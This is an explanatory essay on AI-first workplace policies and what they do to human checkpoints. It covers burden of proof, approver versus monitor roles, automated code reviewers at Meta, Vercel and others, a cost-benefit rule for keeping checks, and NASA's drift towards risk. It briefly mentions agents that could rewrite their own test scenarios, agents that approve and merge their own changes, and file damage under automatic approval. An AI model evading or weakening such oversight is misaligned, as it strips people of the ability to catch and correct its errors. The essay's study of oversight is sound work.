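# When AI Is the Default and People Must Justify Their Inclusion: What Happens to Human Checkpoints

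## What does it mean for people to have to justify their place in a workflow?

An AI-first policy is an organisation's rule that staff must try or use AI before they hire, assign or consult a person. Previously, whoever wanted to automate a piece of work usually had to justify it, and people kept doing the work until someone did. Under an AI-first policy, whoever wants a person involved must justify that instead. In many jobs, this affects little beyond cost and quality. It matters more where the person was there to stop mistakes, as in the release of new software to a live payment system.

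Suppose a payments company wants to change the code that detects when a shop has charged a customer twice. A mistake could refund thousands of valid payments before anyone notices, so companies that run such systems normally have people review changes first. Mojaloop's *Change management*, a guide for payment hub operators, describes a procedure in which a named change approver reviews each request before it goes to a change advisory board, a committee that vets planned changes.

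A workflow can require a person to approve that change unless someone shows that approval is unnecessary, or it can let the AI proceed unless someone shows that the change needs a person.

The AI is an agent, which means it has tools that let it act as well as answer. It can run code, edit files, send messages or make a payment, and it plans several steps towards a goal that a user has set. Here it could read the request, rewrite the code, test it and put it live.

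With good evidence, a company would keep people on the risky changes and drop them from the trivial ones under either rule. The rules lead to different outcomes when the evidence is thin. For example, an agent might finish a change on Friday evening and pass its tests without anyone knowing whether those tests cover refunds in foreign currencies. The change would wait until Monday under the person-approves rule but go live under the AI-proceeds rule.

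*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the default path as the one a process follows when no agent outside it intervenes. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever carries it loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The default in a real system can be found by checking what happens when an approval request gets no reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent pause. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends the same and advises denying the action when human supervisors are out of reach.

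The default and the burden of justification usually go together, but not always. A company might keep the pause on every approval screen and still require its managers to justify having approval screens at all. Each payment change would then wait for a person, even though the approver's post was permanently under review.

A human checkpoint is a point in a workflow where a person can stop, change or refuse an action before it takes effect. The change approver and the board are both examples. A consequential workflow is one where errors cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm. Examples include changing live systems, making decisions about benefits or insurance, and choosing targets in war. Most agent actions are far less consequential. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions by agents running on the company's AI models, and Anthropic's own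 model classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and deploying fixes to live web applications ranked among the riskier groups.

### Hiring, tasks and approval

Public argument about AI-first policies tends to run together three reversals that do different things to a checkpoint.

Under the reversal in hiring, a manager must show that AI cannot do a job before adding staff. Shopify's chief executive announced such a rule in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The consultancy Forrester objected in *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* that nobody can prove a negative. A hiring rule does not affect the approval of the payment change, which the same person still signs off the next morning.

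When the default for a task is reversed, staff give the work to an agent first, and a person does it only if the agent fails or someone explains why the agent should not try. The agent now writes the duplicate-charge fix, but a person still approves it.

Approval is also reversed at the checkpoint, where the agent's action goes ahead unless a check stops it. That check may be a person watching or an automated reviewer, which is a model or classifier that approves or blocks another AI system's actions in place of a person. Meta moved in this direction with its product privacy reviews. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the company was automating "low-risk decisions", such as those on data deletion and retention, to free its teams for more complicated ones. For commercial agents, *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a 2026 review of user permissions, found that the only alternative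 to asking the user is often an automated reviewer over which the user has little or no control.

So only the approval reversal explicitly removes a checkpoint. The other two can make a checkpoint less thorough even if every approval rule stays in place. Financial firms in a British review of technology changes made an average of 35,000 changes each in 2019, or about 140 per working day. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the job would occupy three reviewers full time. If agents tripled the number of changes and a hiring rule kept the number of reviewers at three, each change would get less than three and a half minutes.

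People can also lose their knowledge of the work. IMDA warns that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks on which new staff usually train, and that users may lose the basic knowledge they would need to run a process by hand. An engineer who approves payment code in five years may never have written any. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents itself wears down the attention and skill it requires. This is a position paper, and much of its support comes from research on older kinds of automation.

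The opposite could also happen. An engineer who no longer writes routine fixes has more time to review risky ones, which was roughly Meta's reasoning. The employer decides whether that time goes into review or into more output.

### Approving, watching and finding out afterwards

A person can have one of three roles in relation to an agent's action. Baum and Laux call someone a "gate" if the process can't produce a decision without their approval, and a "switch" if they monitor a process that runs by itself unless they intervene. In the third role, a person reads the logs or the weekly audit afterwards, so they can change how the system behaves in future but can't stop actions it has already taken.

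The step from gate to switch can look tiny. Baum and Laux compare two neighbouring levels of a well-known automation scale from 2000. At the lower level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority. For the payment change, it is the entire reversal, because the same engineer sits at the same screen but the change now goes ahead if the engineer does nothing.

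A monitor, unlike an after-the-fact reader, can act before the change takes effect, however long that takes. If the agent's changes queue overnight and an engineer reads the batch at eight before releasing it, the engineer is a checkpoint. An engineer who looks at a dashboard five minutes after release is not a checkpoint for that change, though they may limit the damage by reversing it. If the agent deploys in two seconds, even someone with the title of "monitor" only finds out afterwards.

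Many real systems mix the positions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a user as an "approver" when the agent asks only after a failure or before a high-risk step, and as an "observer" when the user has only activity logs and an emergency off switch. A payments company might let the agent change the wording on a receipt without asking, but make it ask before it changes code that moves money. The default then applies to any action nobody thought to list. IMDA recommends blocking new kinds of action that have no approval policy, while an AI-proceeds rule would let them through.

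The usual phrase for these arrangements, "human in the loop", is ambiguous, so a company that promises one could mean quite different things. A 2025 Axios article found the phrase applied to people who prompt a chatbot, people who take over to enter payment details, and people who check finished work. Baum and Laux use it only for the gate. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses it for nearly the opposite arrangement, in which AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively.

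People also move from one position to another without any policy requiring it. When Anthropic studied its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2026, the default settings required users to approve each action. New users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring them. That is plausible, but the figures do not show whether users interrupted at the dangerous moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

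Human approval can go from required to optional without reversing the burden of proof. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a participant who spoke about the energy industry wanted people to approve everything at the start. Once confidence in the system had grown, the participant said, "we can incrementally release the human". Because the evidence has to come before the person is removed, the burden stays with whoever wants to remove them.

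### Did the check work in the first place?

Deciding where to include people is harder because human reviewers do not reliably catch mistakes. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. Another is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many approval requests, most of them harmless. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Baum and Laux conclude that someone who must click "approve" on every decision but does so without judgement provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared monitor may protect people better.

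The evidence therefore has to answer a particular question. Does the reversal remove checks that worked, or checks that had already stopped working?

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions went through on automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, users had a checkpoint but could not use it because the approval prompt was uninformative, typically showing a command but not what it would do to the files. Because the collection consists of failures, it cannot show how often a prompt led someone to refuse a harmful action.

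Doubts about approval also predate agents. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority mentioned above, covered more than a million changes to live systems in 2019. Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none that year. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. The regulator wrote that this raised questions about how effective the boards were.

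The evidence raises these questions without settling them. Major changes are harder, so they would fail more often under any board. Engineers who know a board will review their proposals may prepare better or drop weak ones. The same review found fewer incidents at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year, some evidence that oversight of the whole process helps. It also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases did better.

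An approval rate can't show whether a board is worth keeping, because it doesn't show which changes the board rejected. That requires the catch rate, the share of real errors or dangerous actions that a check stops. Suppose there are 1,000 payment changes, 40 of which would break something, and two boards that each reject 40. One board rejects at random and stops one or two of the bad changes. The other knows the system and stops 30. Both approve 96% of what they see. Abolishing the random board saves everyone's time and adds only one or two failures, while abolishing the competent one raises the number of failures from 10 to 40. A company that has never measured its board's catch rate doesn't know which kind it has, and under the AI-proceeds rule it loses the board either way.

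## Which organisations have made AI the default, and what do their rules say?

The AI-first rules that drew the most public attention came from chief executives and covered staffing but not approval. The rules that remove checkpoints appear mostly in engineering blogs, a research paper and internal slides, and they describe in far more detail when a person still gets involved.

### Rules about staffing

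Shopify, a Canadian company that makes software for online shops, has the best-known hiring rule. In a March 2025 memo, its chief executive, Tobias Lütke, wrote that any team wanting more staff or resources first had to show "why they cannot get what they want done using AI". Nolan reported in *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can't do jobs* (2025) that the memo applied to everyone at the company, including Lütke and the executive team.

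A team that wants to hire must therefore justify it, but the memo doesn't specify what would count as proof. It sets no accuracy standard for the AI and exempts no kind of job, so a team that needs another fraud analyst faces the same test as one that needs another copywriter. According to Computing's *Shopify CEO to employees*, Lütke suggested that teams ask what their area would look like with autonomous AI agents already on the team. People whose job is to check things would look unnecessary in that exercise, because a reviewer who approves 96% of changes produces the same result on most days as software that approves everything.

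The memo also added questions about AI use to performance and peer reviews. Lütke presented them as a way to help people learn to use AI well. That could include checking its output, although he did not mention checking.

It is unclear how much the rule held down staffing. Shopify had already cut 14% of its workforce in 2022 and 20% in 2023, and its headcount fell from 8,300 to 8,100 during 2024. In March 2025, its finance chief told investors that headcount could stay roughly flat. The memo looks like a procedure for enforcing a limit that managers already faced.

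Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, announced a broader policy in 2025. *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a plan to evaluate employees on their AI use, replace contractors with AI, and let a team grow only if it could not automate the work. The last part matches Shopify's rule. Replacing contractors makes AI the default for their tasks. If those contractors also read the lessons before learners did, replacing them could remove a check that nobody had listed as one.

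Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, announced results and forecasts more than a rule, though commentators often group Klarna with these two. He said the company's chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents, and Computing reported his speculation that a workforce of roughly 4,000 could fall to 2,000. Neither statement would help a manager decide when a customer's case must go to a person.

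### Rules about who writes and reads code

Software companies have gone furthest in making AI the default for tasks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in a February 2026 post that staff should treat an AI agent as the "tool of first resort". He wanted most workflows to need no extra permissions, but he also wanted a named person to be accountable for any code the company adds to its shared codebase.

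Making someone accountable for a change is a weaker safeguard than a checkpoint, because that person can answer for the change without having read it. The payments company could put an engineer's name on the duplicate-charge fix and still let it go live overnight. Permissions probably matter more in practice, since an agent that needs no extra permission won't have to stop for approval.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how one OpenAI team used Codex, the company's coding agent, to build an internal product of about a million lines of code over five months. The team grew from three engineers to seven, and none of them wrote any code by hand. The work went through roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them.

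People on that team may review pull requests but "aren't required to", and other agents do nearly all the reviewing. The agent that wrote the change revises it until the reviewing agents approve it, and often merges it itself. It turns to a person "only when judgment is required", and apparently the agent decides when that is.

Lopopolo still describes people as "in the loop" because they choose the priorities, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and validate outcomes, but none of these tasks requires them to approve individual changes.

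The team argued that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo adds that the same approach would be irresponsible where output is low, and that other teams should not expect it to work without similar investment in tools and structure. The argument suits a product with a few hundred internal users, where the team can quickly correct a bad merge. It applies much less well to the refund code, because fixing the code later does not reverse thousands of mistaken refunds.

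Tessl, a software company that reported Lopopolo's account of the project, wrote that the team came to trust the quality of the code "by necessity", when a third engineer joined and pull requests multiplied faster than the team could review them. The energy-industry participant quoted earlier, by contrast, wanted people to step back only after the system had earned confidence. OpenAI's team did build automated checks on the structure of the code, and for a while it spent every Friday cleaning up what Lopopolo calls "AI slop", before giving agents that job too.

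StrongDM has the strictest rules. Its AI team began in July 2025 with a charter that included the words "Hands off!" *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) says this led to two rules, that people must not write code and must not review it. Engineers on the team cannot do either, even if they have a good reason. McCarthy also suggests they ask themselves "Why am I doing this?", implying that the model should be doing it instead.

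People still write the specifications and shape the test scenarios, which the team often keeps outside the codebase so agents cannot rewrite them. The rules cover code but not who decides to release a product to customers. They also came from a very small team, which had three people when Willison visited in October 2025 (*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison 2026). Willison was impressed by the testing but noted that the product managed user permissions across connected services, and called security software "the last thing you would expect" from unreviewed AI code.

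Cost may limit how far StrongDM's approach spreads. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room for improvement. Willison estimates that this comes to about $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting at that price.

### Meta's product risk reviews

Before 2025, Meta could not release a new feature for Instagram or WhatsApp until risk assessors had approved it, and people did almost all of those assessments. Internal documents obtained by Allyn and Bond (2025) for *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* show that the company planned to automate up to 90% of them.

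Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself verifies that it has met those requirements before launch. A person reviews the project in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. According to the slide that Allyn and Bond saw, manual review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether a project gets it.

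That choice belongs to the people with the most to lose from a delay. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not evaluated mainly on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch products. Krieger had seen earlier self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

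Meta disputed the report. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said staff write the rules in advance and a system applies them. In his example, a product would pass through a set of data deletion rules before a final human review. He also said anything the automated review flags, or the rules do not cover, goes to a person.

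Sherman nevertheless confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so much of the dispute is over what to call them. If people wrote the rule "delete location data after 90 days" and software checks that a product follows it, people did make a decision, but they made it before the product existed. Nobody has asked whether this product raises a problem they never thought of. Much therefore depends on whether the system can recognise that a case falls outside its rules, and on whether the product team's answers to the questionnaire give it enough information to do so.

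The two accounts also differ on how much the process covers. Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", but the documents showed the company considering automation for AI safety, youth risk and content such as violence and falsehoods. Sherman's own list of the first areas included AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. Both accounts could be accurate if Meta automates only the simple questions within each sensitive area.

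Users in the European Union are partly exempt because Meta's European headquarters in Ireland still makes decisions about their products and data, according to an internal announcement. Meta said it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person assesses, but an audit is a checkpoint only if it happens before launch.

### Letting software approve changes

Meta has published a much more exact rule for its code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, by Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), describes RADAR, a system that reviews code changes and can merge them. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

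Meta built it because unreviewed code was piling up. The number of changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, the changes had roughly doubled in length, and the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in changes per developer to AI agents. Meta had made agents a normal way to write code and then had too few people to review it, much like the small team at OpenAI.

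A model first scores each change for how likely it is to cause harm, chiefly an incident in a live system. To proceed, a change from an AI tool must normally rank among the 20% with the lowest risk. The limit is 50% for types of automated task with a strong safety record, and the default for code written by people is 5%. A task type qualifies for automatic merging only if it has caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and engineers have rarely rejected or reversed its changes.

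A language model then reviews the change. It can accept the change only if it classifies every part as a type known to be safe, such as the removal of unused code, and gives a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk rules out automatic acceptance. For code written by people, the rules also exclude open-source code, anything covered by a US financial reporting law, and code that already requires additional reviews.

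These rules require the agent's side to produce the evidence. The exception is software that makes the same mechanical edit in many places without a language model. Once someone has vetted the tool, its edits don't need individual AI review.

The rules are stricter than those for product risk, but easy to loosen. Each part of Meta can set its own risk limit, so a change that waits for an engineer in one unit might go straight through in another. During the rollout, the company relaxed a limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%.

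Adams and colleagues report that engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and that those changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. But RADAR handles the changes that Meta has already picked out as safest, so most of that gap could exist no matter who reviewed them. The figures support the claim that Meta can identify a large pool of changes that rarely cause harm, but they do not show whether engineers would have caught the few harmful ones.

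Vercel, which hosts websites and sells a coding agent, used a simpler rule. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a classifier that rates each pull request as low or high risk. The agent approves the low-risk ones, a person must approve the high-risk ones, and engineers can still ask for a review of anything they submit. The classifier rates a change as low risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code, whereas at Meta a change that fits no safe category goes to a person.

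To offset this, Vercel tuned the classifier to err on the side of caution. It rates 93% of changes that affect data integrity and 92% of security changes as high risk. The other 7% and 8% can merge without a reviewer. Some of these are presumably harmless, but the percentages don't show how many.

Vercel also required evidence before it removed people from the process, although each change now goes ahead unless something looks risky. The classifier first ran without affecting anything, and the team spent about three weeks adjusting it until its ratings matched the company's own risk assessments closely enough. Engineers then saw the ratings and could mark them as wrong, and the agent's approval counted only after that. However, the company's own assessments are easier to match than the record of what later broke.

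At Ona, another software company, an agent's review is enough for a low-risk change, and the company records which engineer merges it. Benjamin Stark of Ona writes that the head of product design and engineering must explicitly approve any change to the agent's criteria or instructions. Replacing the AI model counts as a material change to the policy. This guards against a gap in the other rules, which would let a company test an automated reviewer once and then replace the model inside it.

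Intercom, which makes customer service software, has automated more of its code writing than its code approval. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, AI agents drive over 93% of pull requests in its two main codebases, and just over 19% are approved automatically with no human reviewer. Merged code reaches the live product in 12 minutes on average, so an engineer monitoring those changes would have about that long to find and stop a bad one.

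Anthropic keeps people in the approval step, at least in the review process it recommends and sells. In its guidance on reviewing AI-written code, software runs the same checks on every pull request and ranks the findings by severity. People then judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. logdew's *Claude Code's AI Code Review and Karpathy's autoresearch* (2026) notes that the company's Code Review product comments on changes but does not approve them.

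Anthropic reports that 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments before it introduced Code Review, and 54% did afterwards. The earlier figure suggests that many approvals involved little discussion. It does not mean that reviewers ignored the other 84%, because a good change may need no comment.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, now writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Anthropic calls human review a growing bottleneck, according to GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*. Under those conditions, a company can still require a person's approval while software does most of the reading.

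### What happened next

By September 2026, Lütke was complaining about careless AI use at Shopify. He said on a podcast that staff were throwing "slop grenades" at each other, meaning emails and code they had produced with AI and not properly read. Colleagues then had to review these, he said, and would notice that something was wrong. Reviewers were now doing checks that the sender should have done, while their approval step had not changed.

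In 2026, BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 962 full-time desk workers in the United States. Osmonbekov reports that 52.7% admitted sending colleagues polished-looking AI work that needed fixing, and that this was more common where employers encouraged AI use. Recipients estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month revising such work. The survey does not isolate the effect of company policy, because employers who encourage AI may have staff who use it more, for good and bad work alike.

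Lütke has not turned against agents. *电商巨头：绝大部分企业都用错了AI*, a Chinese report on the same interview from 华尔街见闻, says he estimated that about half of Shopify's pull requests now start automatically from conversations in the company's chat. He also said that machines cannot take responsibility and that people should make the major decisions. That is closer to a rule about checkpoints than anything in the 2025 memo, although he did not say how to tell which decisions are major. In October, *Shopify CEO* (Southern, 2026) reported that he said the answers to the review questions about AI use "didn't matter". He did not withdraw the hiring rule in any of these remarks.

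Duolingo retreated over quality. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said in May 2026 that he had been carried away by how well AI wrote in demonstrations. If the company needed 1,000 stories for learners, he said, about 20% would be "pure slop". Someone would have to find those 200 or so stories, and von Ahn said Duolingo had to be careful not to let them through.

Von Ahn's interviews suggested that Duolingo was bringing people back, but its engineers were loosening a checkpoint at around the same time. In *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI*, Deitke (2026) presented a redesign of the company's code review around a bot that assesses the risk of each pull request. The time to merge fell from 18 hours to 12, and Deitke reported no increase in defects.

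Klarna also partly reversed course and hired people for customer service again. That decision was about who does the work, so it is little evidence of whether anyone checks the chatbot's answers before customers act on them.

Meta also extended automation to content review, which decides what happens to individual posts and advertisements and is separate from the product risk reviews. In *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in June 2026 that AI already did half of this work. The target, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), was for AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year. That is narrower than Hutchinson's headline about staff, because Meta could reach the target and still employ many reviewers on everything else.

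### How common are these rules?

Surveys of AI use are a poor guide to how common such rules are. Anthropic, which sells AI agents, published research in which 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage work and nearly 90% used AI to help with coding. The 57% includes organisations whose agents wait for a person at every stage, and excludes any that have a hiring rule like Shopify's but no agents.

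Figures on human approval come from individual companies and vary widely. Nobody on StrongDM's AI team reviews code. At Vercel, 58% of pull requests in one large codebase merge without a human reviewer, compared with 19% at Intercom. All three are software companies that chose to publicise their practices. A hospital or bank that tried the same thing and gave it up would have less reason to write about it.

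## Why does it matter who carries the burden of proof?

A human checkpoint takes up someone's time and delays work every working day, because a person has to read each request before the work can continue. Nobody can point to the accidents it prevents. When serious errors are rare, a good checkpoint and a useless one can both go months with many approvals and no disasters. Whichever side has the burden of proof will therefore usually have little evidence to offer.

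Evidence of the time human involvement takes is easier to find. Glean, which sells workplace AI software, surveyed 6,000 digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. *Botsitting* (Crick, 2026) reports that they spent an average of 6.4 hours a week giving AI systems context, checking their output and correcting errors. Crick complains that employers often overlook this work, so the people who decide don't see all of the time it takes. Delay is harder to overlook. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) describes a study of Anthropic's own workforce, which found that the company's agents spend more time waiting for people than working. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

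### What a check is worth

A simple rule compares the two sides. Keep the check if

e × d × L > c

where e is the share of cases with a serious error, d is the catch rate, L is the average loss from an error that gets through, and c is the cost of one review, including the delay.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one payment change in 2,000 contains a serious error, the reviewer catches 40% of these errors, each uncaught error costs $50,000, and a review costs $6. The check is then worth 1/2,000 × 0.4 × $50,000, or $10 per change, so the company should keep it. If the agent is just as reliable but the reviewer catches only 10% of errors, the check is worth $2.50, and the company should drop it or find a better reviewer.

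The rule is easy to misapply. The catch rate should include only errors that nothing else would have stopped. If an automated reviewer would catch half of what the person catches, the person adds only $5 per change, which doesn't cover the $6. A company can also underestimate the average loss. If 99 errors in 100 cost almost nothing and the other costs $5 million, the average is about $50,000, but a company could see dozens of errors without seeing an expensive one and conclude that errors are cheap.

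The company's incentive also depends on who bears the losses. If customers bear four-fifths of each one, the check saves the company only $2 per change, so the company has a financial reason to remove a check that saves it and its customers $10 in total. The rule also leaves out good changes that reviewers wrongly block and the extra care engineers take because they expect a review.

### How the burden decides the outcome

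Suppose the company tests the reviewer who catches 40% of errors on 1,000 changes. On average, the trial will contain 0.5 errors and the reviewer will catch 0.2. There is about an 82% chance that the reviewer catches nothing. If the reviewer's defenders carry the burden of proof, they will usually have no caught errors to show, and the company will remove a check that was worth keeping.

The people who want to remove the check do no better if they carry the burden instead. Suppose the trial contains no errors, which happens about 61% of the time, and the company follows every change for long enough to be sure. If something never happens in n cases, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its true rate is roughly 3/n, so the error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate the check would be worth $60 per change, ten times its cost. The check therefore stays, because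 they have not shown that it is safe to remove.

The company would remove the check under one rule and keep it under the other, on the same evidence.

More data can settle the argument. Those who want to remove the check would need about 10,000 changes without an error to show that it costs more than it saves. At the error rate in this example, 10,000 changes would contain about five errors, so they would probably discover that they were wrong. Those who want to keep the check would need about 15,000 changes for a 95% chance of even one catch. The average firm in the British review of technology changes, with 35,000 a year, would reach that number in about five months. An organisation that handles 50 such decisions a year would need three centuries, so who carries the burden of proof there practically determines whether the check stays.

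### Do people stick with the default?

A default can also influence people who are free to reject it. Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. In a summary published by Columbia Business School, they report that preselecting an option shifted choices by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. When there were two options, people chose the preselected one about 27% more. Defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. An AI-first memo from a chief executive is a recommendation, so some managers who are allowed to keep an approval step may drop it anyway.

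That prediction is shaky, because default effects vary widely. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, note that many of the studies in the meta-analysis found no effect or a negative one, and that the features it examined explained only 6.7% of the variation. Choosing whether to donate is also quite different from deciding whether payment code needs a reviewer.

Time pressure may explain some of the difference. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments in which defaults had a bigger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. If this also holds in code review, the default will matter most where reviewers are overloaded, which is also where companies are most tempted to change it.

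### How organisations drift towards risk

The trial treats removal as a single decision, but companies often weaken checks gradually. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argues that workers look for ways to save effort and managers push them to save money, so practice moves towards the edge of what is safe. Systems with several layers of protection are particularly prone to this, because breaching one layer "has no immediate, visible effect". One team at a payments company might think it safe to drop its change approver because the tests will catch any errors, while another thinks it safe to trim the tests because an approver reads every change.

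Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business had made separate decisions about the ship's stability, cargo, passenger numbers, docking and schedules. Each was trying to run their own part efficiently, and none could see the combined effect.

A simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this drift under pressure for better performance. This suggests the theory is coherent, but because the simulation was built from the theory, it isn't evidence of how often real organisations drift this way.

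The best-documented cases come from NASA. When the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, she found that NASA had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed it, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had begun the study because managers appeared to have broken rules. Engineers knew that hot gas was damaging the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. They made repairs, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to accept the damage as a tolerable risk, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance".

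The same thing happened with the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. The original design did not allow for foam strikes, but after enough safe landings NASA came to treat them as a maintenance issue. In 2003, foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke apart on its return. Challenger had been the 25th launch, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) notes that 87 missions then passed without a major incident. By the same calculation as in the trial, 87 safe flights are compatible with a loss rate as high as one in 30. NASA actually lost two shuttles in 113 flights.

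NASA also reversed the burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that before the Challenger and Columbia accidents, managers instead asked worried engineers to prove that it was unsafe. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that built Challenger's boosters, believed that cold weather made the seals more dangerous but said, "I had no data to quantify it." While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing that foam had struck. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures but didn't tell them how. Only the pictures could have helped the engineers establish whether the foam strike was a threat.

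The NASA case is worse than the 1,000-case trial, where evidence was only scarce, because the people who did not carry the burden of proof also controlled access to the evidence. A manager who has to justify keeping a human approver could face the same problem if the company has never paid anyone to record what the approver catches.

Two disasters can't show that reversing the burden of proof usually ends badly, because nobody investigates flights that worried engineers but landed safely. The disasters also give little reason to add more human approvals. NASA had many review panels, and the Board concluded that they produced false confidence. Every responsible person had to sign the flight readiness review, which in practice left no one accountable.

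### The case for making people justify the check

Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT's business school, thinks companies leave far too many decisions to people. Cheek (2026) argues in *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks with AI* that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that insist on involving a person in "decisions that a machine could have made yesterday." He argues that the market moves while managers gather, summarise and debate information. Cheek writes that human hesitation over prices, supply routes and customer queries "is not a safety feature; it is a bottleneck."

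Waiting can do harm as well as cost money. Cheek's example is automatic emergency braking, which can stop a car before the driver notices the danger. Similarly, if Friday evening's payment change fixes a fault that is charging customers twice, holding it until Monday means a weekend of wrong charges. Even a modest delay can change the calculation. If waiting adds $5 per change, the review costs $11 and the 40% reviewer is no longer worth keeping.

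A default in favour of people also protects checks that do nothing. Safety researchers call these "clutter", meaning procedures done in the name of safety that don't make work safer. Research quoted in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* found that organisations demanded evidence before removing a safety activity but not before adding one. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes the same pattern in construction, where companies added broad requirements after serious incidents and then found them hard to remove. One safety coordinator said of an outdated policy that "it does not match what we actually do now."

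The number of required signatures can grow while the attention given to each one shrinks, so clutter is compatible with Rasmussen's view that protections wear away.

Evidence from software is similar. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a Google research programme on software delivery, found no evidence that more formal, external review was associated with fewer failed changes. Slow approval also led teams to release larger batches less often, which DORA associates with more failures, so this kind of check could increase the errors it is meant to prevent. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) reports that Swedbank's regulator found that none of the bank's controls had caught the deviation behind an outage.

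The invented numbers also support this side. If the company keeps the 10% reviewer, it wastes $3.50 per change, or $122,500 a year on 35,000 changes. If it removes the 40% reviewer, it loses $4 per change, or $140,000 a year. The two mistakes cost nearly the same, so the company has little reason to favour the human check when it doesn't know which reviewer it has.

Cheek's examples are less persuasive when the harm is large. Emergency braking adds a check on a human who is still driving the car. It is closer to an automated reviewer that can stop a bad payment change than to an agent that makes the change without approval. The car can also stop, which is fairly safe, while an agent that has already issued thousands of refunds has no equivalent option.

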